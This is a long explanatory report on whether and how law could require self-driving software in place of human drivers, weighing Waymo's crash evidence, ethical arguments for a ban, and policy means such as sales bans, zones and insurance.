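# Requiring AI in place of human operators: the legal and equity barriers

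## What ending human operation would mean, and where matters stand

A mandate for AI operation is a legal rule that requires software to do a job people used to do, or bars people from doing it. Governments have often phased out older products for the public's benefit, such as leaded petrol, incandescent bulbs and analog television. A mandate for AI operation would go further by ending something people do as well as something they buy. The example legal scholars discuss most is human driving. The argument for ending it is that if self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers do, a person who insists on driving exposes everyone else on the road to an avoidable risk.

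### Allowing AI, requiring AI and requiring a person

Human operation means that a person performs the task in real time, such as steering a car, even if software assists. AI operation means that software performs the whole task and nobody needs to watch or take over. A mandate is a legal rule that requires AI operation, or forbids human operation, in a setting that can be as small as one tunnel or as large as a country.

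Public debate tends to confuse three policies. A government can allow AI by removing rules that block the software, while people remain free to drive. It can also require AI, or require a person at the controls or on board, as lawmakers in several US states have proposed for heavy trucks. Almost all the news about driverless cars concerns the first policy. Dropping the steering wheel requirement, for example, would change what manufacturers may build and take nothing from motorists, though readers could mistake it for the first step toward a ban on driving. Requiring AI would take away something people already have and use, so it raises claims about property and liberty that allowing AI does not.

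### Levels of automation and the operating domain

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1 software controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 software does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the software doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. At Level 5 it can do this on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

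Levels 0 to 2 are human operation, however much the software does, and Levels 4 and 5 are AI operation. Level 3 falls in between because no person is driving for long stretches, but a person must still be present. If a statute used only the terms "human-driven" and "driverless", courts would have to decide which one covers Level 3.

Level 4 automation differs from Level 5 in being limited to an operating domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. Every robotaxi (a driverless car hired by the trip) has such a limit. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, extends its service one mapped area at a time. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one round of additions, made within a week. Domains can also shrink, as when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026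 before resuming at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A city that had required AI operation on its freeways that spring would have had to suspend the rule or go without its main robotaxi service there.

Hubbard also reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides, or once every 200 miles or so. Nobody sits in the car or watches it continuously, so the service is driverless in the ordinary sense. But a company legally required to have "no human operation" would want to know whether remote help violates that requirement, and a careful drafter would answer the question in the text.

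### Why driving is the main case

Driving takes place on public roads, where the government already decides who may drive, what vehicles they may use, and how fast they may go. Crashes killed about 40,000 people a year in the United States in the early 2020s, including people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians and families in oncoming cars. A rule against human driving would affect most American households. About 92% of them have a motor vehicle, and the average vehicle is more than twelve years old, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, an April 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review*.

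That last feature makes driving a hard case politically as well as legally. The same article argues that companies with fleets can follow complicated rules better than individual owners can, and that regulators meet less resistance, or at least a different kind, when they burden a few firms rather than tens of millions of motorists. Federal and state governments already demand more crash reporting from automated-driving companies than from private drivers, and some states also demand higher insurance. A mandate would target private drivers, the group legislators have been least willing to regulate.

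People also value driving for reasons other than transport. In *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) favour phasing in a ban on human driving, but they list what would be lost. The car is a symbol tied to history and habit. Driving is a social activity in which strangers of every temperament have to accommodate one another. It also has an egalitarian side, because nearly everyone who drives does so in person, on roads open to all. Seidman and Gaon suspect that these concerns may turn out to be "no more than speed bumps" and treat them mainly as reasons to go slowly. Others would give them more weight, and some of them also appear as constitutional claims.

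The barriers to ending human operation vary by field. In trucking, businesses own most of the machines and can plan for replacing them, but the people who stop driving lose their living rather than a convenience. Much of the traffic also crosses state lines, which gives the federal government a stronger basis for regulating it. In medical diagnosis, the danger falls mainly on the patient, who can be told which method the hospital uses and can sometimes choose. A rule that software must read every scan would bind hospitals and licensed professionals, and no household would have to give up property. Human operation can also end without a struggle over ownership, as it did with elevators. Passengers never owned them, and the attendants disappeared as building owners installed automatic ones.

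### Robotaxi service in late 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By June it was giving more than 500,000 a week (The Next Web, *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*). California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, a state record, although Hubbard calculates that the third quarter as a whole was 3% below the second. By the end of October, Waymo operated in 15 US cities.

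These numbers are large for a new service but small next to the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. That is one Waymo for every 70,000 registered vehicles now, and one for every 14,000 if the plan succeeds. The mileage also overstates how many people the service carries, because nearly half of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter were driven without a rider.

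The business is also not yet clearly profitable. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of some smaller ventures, and Hong reports that this division had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share separately, so the loss per ride is unknown, but today's fares are a poor guide to what travel would cost people who had no other choice.

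Competitors include Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, and Tesla, which has begun producing the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. But *Regulating Robotaxis* observed in April 2026 that companies had so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets. If a mandate applied today, a family would have little chance of complying by buying a different car. It would have to hire rides from a company, where one operates, or stop travelling by car.

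No known law in any country requires cars on public roads to be driven by AI. The nearest precedents are rules that require software to back up a human operator. Congress ordered railroads in 2008 to install positive train control, which stops a train when the engineer misses a signal or a speed limit, and in 2024 the US auto safety regulator issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars. In both cases a person still operates the machine, and the software can override them.

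Human driving might also end without a mandate. In *Hands Off the Wheel*, Pearl (2020) predicts that human-driven cars will disappear from US roads and that law will have little to do with it. She compares this to the shift from horses to cars. In 1904 mobs in New York attacked automobiles at least thirteen times, but by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. She attributes that change mostly to price, convenience and changing taste, and less to statutes and lawsuits. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a buyer in 1908 could choose among the products of 255 American manufacturers, while a buyer in 2026 does not yet have a comparable choice of driverless cars. If Pearl is right about the longer run, a mandate would matter mostly to people who had not switched by then because they lacked the money, had no service available, or liked to drive.

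### The steering-wheel rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, sets equipment requirements for new cars in its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, whose drafters assumed a human driver. The brake standard, for instance, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as an unworkable barrier for a car with no manual controls. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors gave up its Origin, a driverless vehicle without certain manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Transport Topics (2026). Waymo has avoided the problem by adapting ordinary cars and keeping the wheel and pedals.

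In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. On 9 July its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in a television interview that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement for such vehicles too, adding that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in them. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that he gave no date. The agency has kept to the same course, and in October it proposed lighting rules for automated vehicles, including cyan lamps. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) treats the proposal as largely a favour to Tesla.

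These measures allow AI to replace human operators but don't require it. Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, points out that under the brake proposal, cars that a person can drive would have to keep all their current manual controls. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, contrasts the US approach with that of the EU, which has tightened its rules for human drivers and now requires new cars to have a camera that monitors the driver's attention.

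The American changes could still matter to a future mandate because they are giving federal law a category of vehicle designed never to be driven by a human. A rule limiting new sales to such vehicles would need that category. But as of June 2026 NHTSA had not proposed any standard for how well driving software must perform, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and the agency was still developing one in July. American manufacturers also certify their own cars, whereas European authorities approve a model before it goes on sale. So no US agency has yet declared any driving software good enough to replace people, and a legislature that wanted to require such software would have to write its own performance test or wait for one.

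### How US law divides the power and tests its use

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, and the federal vehicle standards rest on its power to regulate commerce among the states. A federal agency such as NHTSA has only the authority that Congress has given it by statute. The states don't need a listed power to act, because they hold a general authority, called the police power, to regulate for health, safety and welfare. By long practice, the federal government regulates the design of cars, and the states license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic code. The Supreme Court upheld a state's registration and licensing rules for motorists as early as 1915, in *Hendrick v. Maryland*.

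A legislature may have the power to act and still use it unlawfully. When someone claims that a law violates their liberty or treats them unequally, the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Under rational-basis review, a court upholds a law that is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The challenger must show that the law fails this test, and the legislature does not have to prove that its reasoning was sound. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. It accepted that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but thought the legislature could have had reasons for it.

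Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts a fundamental right, such as free speech, or classifies people by race. It shifts the burden to the government, which must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling aim. (A middle test applies mainly to distinctions by sex and some limits on speech.) Suppose a state banned human driving in its largest city. Under rational-basis review, it would be enough that legislators could reasonably believe that software crashes less. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to defend its evidence and explain why milder measures, such as speed limiters, alcohol locks or a harder driving test, could not achieve the same result. Saving lives would surely count as a compelling aim, but the ban could fail the narrow tailoring requirement because it would apply to careful drivers as well as drunk ones.

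### The order of decisions

A lawmaker considering a mandate first has to decide whether the safety evidence justifies one, and for which roads and conditions. The lawmaker then has to choose the means, because a ban on selling new human-driven cars, a ban on using existing ones and a steep insurance premium impose very different burdens. That choice determines whether a city, a state or Congress has the authority to act, and whether owners can demand compensation under the Constitution's rule against taking property without payment. It also shapes the liberty and equal-treatment claims that a court will hear.

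A lawmaker then has to decide who cannot afford the change and how much public money they should get. The ban that is cheapest to enact may turn out to cost the most to make fair, in which case the lawmaker has to choose another. The last step is to set the dates and exemptions, which opponents often attack first.

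## Deciding whether safer AI justifies a mandate

A legislator who wants to ban human driving for safety has to show that software crashes less than the people it would replace, and that the difference justifies forbidding something most American adults do routinely, usually without hurting anyone. Researchers now have good crash data for one company on city streets, and poor data or none for everything else. Since at least 2016, philosophers and lawyers have debated whether greater safety would justify a ban, but most of them assumed driverless cars that are cheaper and easier to get than those available in 2026.

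### What "safer" has to specify

A claim that software is safer than a human driver means little unless we know which drivers it was compared with. The average driver is the easiest to measure because police reports and traffic counts cover everyone, but that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, and so would someone in a new car with automatic braking. A mandate would apply to all these drivers, so if the software beat only the average, the law would move some people into a car that drives worse than they do.

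How much safer the software looks also depends on which roads are used for the comparison. According to Waymo, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco it serves and 1.95 in Phoenix. Software with the same injury crash rate in both cities would look like a much bigger improvement in San Francisco.

A legislature also has to choose which harms to count. Deaths matter most but are much rarer than minor collisions, which do little damage. Injuries to people outside the car are the most relevant to a mandate, because the law usually lets adults risk their own safety. Since companies have an interest in the result, a legislature would want figures that outsiders can check, judged by a test it wrote beforehand.

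### Waymo's crash record

Almost all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, because no other operator publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, and a crash rate can't be worked out without that number. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

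| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In the most severe category, Waymo had about three crashes, while 58 would be expected at the human rate. Compared with the human rate, Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

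Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a smaller figure by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies operating automated cars. Those reports include scrapes too minor for a human driver to report, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, over a short distance, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

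The San Francisco figure contrasts with the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for the same city. The two analyses cover different years and harms and use different benchmarks, so both numbers can be right. But if a statute required software to be at least 50% safer than people, Waymo would pass on one measure and fail on the other.

Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance.

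### What the critics dispute

Zipper's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) reports doubts from several independent researchers. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper he was "quite confident" that driverless cars would eventually prove safer, but objected that Waymo decides what to release and that its cars have mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo answered that it posts its crash and location data online. The speed objection is strong against applying Waymo's record to freeways but weaker against the comparison itself, because the human benchmark also excludes freeways. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a direct reply to Zipper, puts Waymo's rate of serious injury at about a tenth of the human rate. The IIHS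 study, published six months after Zipper's essay, supplies some of the outside analysis that Liu wanted, although it still relies on Waymo for the mileage.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that a robotaxi between fares has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate makes its driving look safer than it is. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in the federal reports, where 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is rough, because trips with passengers may use different routes and hours. Waymo's best answer is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the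 same 82%. The software does seem to avoid hard collisions, but a mandate would put people who now drive into these cars, which would probably make the injury figures somewhat worse.

Crash averages can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the agency began asking whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo reported no collisions, so the incidents do not appear in its injury rates. Unlike one motorist's bad driving, a software fault can affect every car in the fleet. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major update.

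Waymo's software and remote staff also produced its safety record together. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that anyone making a safety claim should explain what those staff do. This matters more as a mandate covers more driving. Waymo's California cars send a request for help about once every 200 miles, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, a nationwide switch would generate about 16 billion requests a year.

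### Counting deaths

The main purpose of a mandate is to prevent deaths, which are the hardest harm to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 1.13 US road deaths per 100 million miles in 2018, 1.11 in 2019 and about 1.34 in 2022. Suppose that software has driven m miles without a death, and a legislature wants 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so software with a true rate of r deaths per mile has a chance of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without one. The legislature needs enough miles that this chance would be less than 5% for software as deadly as the average driver. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm ≈ 3, so the distance is 3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million, or about 273 million miles.

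Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths. Zipper counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The same test requires about 570 million miles if two deaths count against the software, and about 705 million if three do. A legislature could count only deaths that the software caused, but a fair comparison would then have to count only deaths that human drivers caused, and the ordinary death rate doesn't separate those out.

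Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing Waymo's miles by its deaths gives a worse rate than the average American driver's. Waymo's two deaths are too few to support that conclusion, since average drivers would have caused about 1.6 over the same distance. The calculation also counts against Waymo every death in any crash involving one of its cars, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles the crash involved.

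A system that killed half as often as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of passing a zero-death test over 273 million miles. A legislature could instead allow some deaths and require more miles. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2016 that demonstrating safety from miles driven would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Koopman's more recent estimate for Waymo is about 2 billion. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take more than eight more years to reach Koopman's figure, though a larger fleet would shorten the wait. If each major software update restarted the count, even the 273-million-mile test would take about sixteen months per version.

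Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test whether deaths alone have fallen, and it reports them together with serious injuries. A 95% reduction in the combined category is strong evidence that the software prevents severe crashes. But serious injuries far outnumber deaths in ordinary traffic, so deaths might have fallen by much less, and a legislator who promises a particular number of lives saved is extrapolating.

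### The argument for a ban

In the simplest argument for a mandate, the law professor Michael Dorf wrote in 2016 that once self-driving cars are safer, affordable and widely available, banning human drivers would save many lives and prevent many more injuries. His argument depends on how many deaths and injuries a ban would prevent, so anything that reduces that number weakens it.

More driving could shrink the safety gain considerably. If software has 20% fewer crashes per mile but total driving rises by 30%, Zipper points out, crashes go up by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. A 54% rise in driving would cancel the 35% reduction that IIHS found in San Francisco. With Waymo's 82% reduction, driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the gain. Waymo puts the break-even point at 80% more driving, which is lower than its 82% reduction implies. Waymo's cars carry no passengers for nearly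 half of their California miles, so moving everyone by robotaxi could nearly double the mileage even if nobody travelled further. Dorf's argument therefore holds if the large reductions are confirmed, but may fail if the small ones are typical.

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) based their case on the person at risk. Once software drives better than people, they argued, anyone who takes the wheel exposes others to danger that they need not bear, and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". At that point driving should be illegal. Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, thought that Sparrow and Howard had given little argument for this, and supplied one:

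1. If one way of reaching a goal puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury than another way that is equally available, about as effective and about as cheap, a person must not use the riskier way.
2. Driving puts others at significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. A driverless car serves the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones and cost about the same, driving on public roads is wrong.

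Bhargava and Berkey support the opening premise with the example of drunk driving, which everyone agrees is wrong even though staying sober or finding a lift can be a nuisance. They think the best explanation is that people must accept modest burdens to spare others a significant risk. The same principle would apply to all human driving once a safer substitute exists.

An act can be wrong without the state being justified in forbidding it, so a mandate for driverless cars needs a further argument. One such argument compares it to a vaccine mandate. An unvaccinated person endangers others, as a human driver does, and in both cases the protection grows as more people take part. The European Commission estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On this view, two common objections to vaccine mandates don't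 apply to driverless cars. A vaccine adds a small new risk, while a driverless car reduces one that drivers already accept, and riding in one involves no bodily intrusion. The point about bodily intrusion holds up, but the comparison is weaker on cost, because governments usually give vaccines away and a car is among the most expensive things a household buys.

Bhargava and Berkey's conclusion also doesn't apply yet, because it requires driverless cars to match ordinary ones in availability, cost and usefulness, and to pose less risk to others. The evidence on risk looks good for some streets, but the other conditions aren't met in 2026, when an ordinary household can't buy a driverless car. By "autonomous vehicle" they also mean Level 5, and no such car exists. They measure cost for each person and each trip, so an extra five dollars might be trivial on a long journey but too much for a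 run to the supermarket. People who already own an ordinary car may do no wrong by continuing to drive it for years. Bhargava and Berkey therefore favour a ban on producing and selling new human-driven cars, with existing ones staying on the road for a transition period.

### How much extra risk the law should forbid

The most direct attack on these arguments is a 2022 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. It starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, read to mean that the state may forbid an act only if it violates someone else's rights. The paper accepts that people have a right against significant unnecessary risks, but not against tiny ones, since a jogger might knock someone over but wrongs nobody by going out. Suppose someone drives purely for fun and exposes others to a risk of X. Staying at home would have made that risk roughly zero, so all of X is unnecessary. Someone who drives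 to work when software could have done the driving adds an unnecessary risk of only X minus Y, where Y is the risk from the software. If the drive for fun violates nobody's rights, the paper concludes, neither does the commute, so the state may not ban it. Morality might still require people to choose the software.

Bhargava and Berkey would reject the premise about the joyride, since they accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even today. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) also favour a ban once driverless cars are significantly safer, and they deny that the risk in ordinary traffic is negligible.

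Much of the disagreement depends on how one measures extra risk. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile drive has roughly a 1 in 9 million chance of killing someone. (The 2022 article gives a rate of one death per 1.08 million miles, but its own totals imply one per 93 million, which helps its case.) Suppose for illustration that drinking multiplies the danger by ten. If a sober driver's risk is one unit, a drunk driver adds nine more, whereas a sober driver who declines the software adds less than one. Drunk driving is therefore much worse if we compare differences in risk, as the harm-principle argument must. Sparrow and Howard's slogan is persuasive because it compares ratios, and a sober driver whose rate is five or ten times that of the software then looks a lot like a drunk one.

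Existing road law mostly sets a minimum standard. A state licenses anyone who passes its test and keeps to its limits on speed and alcohol, even if a safer driver is available. Bhargava and Berkey would count an extra risk of 5 or 10% as significant when it falls on a large population. The Swiss Re figures imply that the newest cars have very roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than cars in general, yet no legislature treats driving an older car as a serious wrong. Bhargava and Berkey can reply that older cars are cheaper, and that their principle excuses people for whom the safer option costs much more. But it would not excuse a rich collector who drives an old car by choice.

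The public may expect more of software than of human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating human drivers' safety record. A case for a mandate doesn't need flawless software. But a legislature that applied the "safe enough" standard consistently would license both good software and good drivers, so it would need another reason to exclude the drivers.

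### Careful drivers and the value of driving

A driver with forty years of clean driving may object that a comparison with the average driver doesn't apply to them. No study answers this directly. Waymo simulates an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. We can roughly estimate the effect of excluding drunk drivers. Crashes involving them accounted for 28% of US road deaths in 2016. If they drove hardly any of the miles, the death rate per mile for sober drivers would be about 72% of the average. If the same share applies to injury crashes, software with an injury crash rate 82% below the average driver's would still be about 75% below a sober driver's.

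A careful person would therefore have to be more than five times safer than average to match the software. Some people may be, on some streets, but police and licensing offices have no way to identify them, and even careful drivers sometimes drive badly. The objection is far stronger where the software's advantage is only 35%, because a large share of drivers might beat it.

Bhargava and Berkey treat the pleasure of driving as a minor loss. Drinkers also give up a pleasure when they have to stay sober to drive, and nobody thinks that excuses drunk driving. Enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and racetracks. Müller and Gogoll also end by proposing a way to reconcile a ban with people's fondness for driving. These arguments address the loss of pleasure better than the loss of control. At present, a person who gives up driving depends on a company's prices, service area and willingness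 to carry them. Even people who never enjoyed driving would lose that control, though they would lose less of it if households could own driverless cars.

### Whether cheaper measures would do

Zipper's last objection is that governments have cheaper ways to save lives. He lists devices that stop cars from exceeding the speed limit, restrictions on oversized SUVs and pickups, traffic cameras, roundabouts and protected cycle lanes, and he notes that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and without robotaxis. A government can do all of this and still allow driverless cars. The objection is stronger against a mandate, because these measures could reduce the extra safety gained by banning human driving. If a speed limiter costing a few hundred dollars removed most of the danger from human driving, the remaining difference might no longer be "significant"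 in Bhargava and Berkey's sense, and their argument would then not support a ban.

The evidence so far suggests that in-car aids don't make human drivers as safe as the software. Automatic braking roughly halves the rear-end crashes a car causes, according to Waymo, but those are only about a quarter of all crashes. In the Swiss Re comparison, drivers of the newest cars (2018 to 2021 models) were still far less safe than the software. No one has run the same comparison against drivers with mandatory speed limiters on redesigned streets. A legislature could order that trial before banning human drivers, and opponents could fairly complain if it did not.

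### How far a mandate could reach

The evidence covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. A mandate that stayed within the evidence would therefore be local. It could cover city streets like those where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles, in similar weather, and would leave freeways, snowy regions and country roads to human drivers.

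A mandate may also need limits based on light and time of day. Jang cites an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that automated vehicles had accidents at dawn and dusk 5.25 times as often as comparable human-driven ones. That study mixed driverless cars with ones that assist a driver, so its result may not apply well to Waymo. Still, a legislature would want the figure for driverless cars alone before it banned people from driving at those hours.

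The evidence also covers only one company, Waymo. A law that required "AI operation" would let in software from Tesla or Zoox, neither of which publishes the mileage needed to judge it. Naming Waymo in the statute would give it a monopoly. The alternative is a performance test open to any company. The law would specify the comparison group, the harms, the minimum mileage and the auditor, and would end human driving on a class of roads only after enough systems had passed. That requires better data than NHTSA collects. IIHS says the federal reports are too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously, and Teoh and colleagues say their own method of reading each crash description is unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

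Some of the safety benefit may depend on removing human drivers altogether, which a narrow mandate would not do. About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and Jang finds that a driverless car in a serious rear-end crash rarely runs into the other vehicle. Most of those crashes might disappear in a district without human drivers. Nobody has observed such a district, so this is a prediction that a trial in a small area could test. The trial would need a plan for outages, when people may have to drive again.

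Extending a mandate to more roads would have to wait until AI has driven enough miles on them. Evidence for freeways should come as Waymo expands its service there. Rural roads have few passengers to attract a robotaxi company, so the evidence for banning human driving there may never accumulate unless a government pays for the driving.

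## Choosing the means: sales bans, road bans, zones, insurance and liability

A legislator who trusts the safety evidence for some streets still has to choose a legal instrument. The state can ban the sale or use of human-driven cars. It can also make driving slower or more expensive and leave the choice to motorists. Courts can raise the cost of driving without a new statute.

### Six ways a technology gives way

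Pearl places the forces that retire a technology on a spectrum by how much they depend on law. Product bans depend on it most, followed by restrictions on the time, place or manner of use, such as speed limits, and then private lawsuits. Economic incentives, convenience and consumer preference depend on it least.

To support her view that nonlegal forces matter most, Pearl points out that no American jurisdiction seems to have banned horses from public roads in the early twentieth century, and by the time some cities banned horse-drawn carriages, almost nobody objected. She compares the law in such cases to a "clean-up crew" that deals with the last few holdouts. A ban on human driving would likewise be easy to pass once most people have switched, but by then it wouldn't save many lives. An earlier ban could save many lives but would meet fierce resistance.

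A legislature can also use the nonlegal forces to discourage human driving. Pearl suggests restricting human drivers to a single lane, setting their speed limit 40 miles per hour below that of driverless cars, testing them harder and more often, and halving the staff of licensing offices so that people wait longer. She thinks these steps would have much the same effect as a ban without its constitutional problems. The staffing cut is the weakest of these ideas, because longer waits would take wages from hourly workers but usually not from salaried ones, and because voters would have good reason to resent a government that deliberately made its own services worse.

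The table compares eight means by what each would do to someone who owns an ordinary car today.

| Means | Owner of an existing car | Fall in human driving | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | Keeps it and may resell it | Slow, at most about 6% of cars a year | Used cars cost more |
| Use ban everywhere | Can't drive it on public roads | Immediate | Claims for compensation, and many people have no substitute |
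| AI-only zone | Must leave it at the boundary | Immediate inside the zone, none outside | Burden on people who live or work there |
| AI-only lanes or hours | Loses some road space or some hours | Small | Night workers, congestion in the remaining lanes |
| Toll on human drivers | Pays for each trip | Modest at politically likely prices | Takes a larger share of a small income |
| Stricter licensing | Must pass a harder test | Slow | Older and disabled drivers lose licences first |
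| Higher insurance prices | Pays more each year | Unknown | Poor drivers pay or go uninsured |
| Liability | Pays more after a crash | Slow and uneven | Drivers learn the rule only after breaking it |

### The light bulb as a model for a sales ban

Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so even a perfect sales ban would replace only about 6% of the country's vehicles annually. The United States has tried a similar policy on a much cheaper product, the incandescent light bulb.

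The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 limited how much electricity a bulb could use for a given amount of light, measured in lumens, without outlawing any technology by name. The early limits, phased in from 2012 to 2014, required household bulbs to be roughly 25% more efficient, and halogen bulbs could meet them. The later limit was much harder to meet. The act required the Department of Energy to consider a minimum of 45 lumens per watt, while an old 60-watt bulb gives about 14 and a halogen bulb not many more.

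Congress also included a clause that the department calls the backstop. If the department did not complete a rule on the act's terms by January 2017, or if its rule saved less energy than a minimum of 45 lumens per watt would, the department had to prohibit the sale of any general-purpose bulb below that minimum from 1 January 2020.

Opponents tried to repeal the standards in 2011, but their bill won only a simple majority in the House under a procedure that required two-thirds. Congress then barred the Department of Energy from spending money to enforce the wattage limits, and renewed that bar until May 2017. According to the department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022), the rule that eventually imposed the 45-lumen limit, the spending bar also stopped the department from doing the analysis that the act required, so it missed the deadline it had to meet to keep the backstop from applying.

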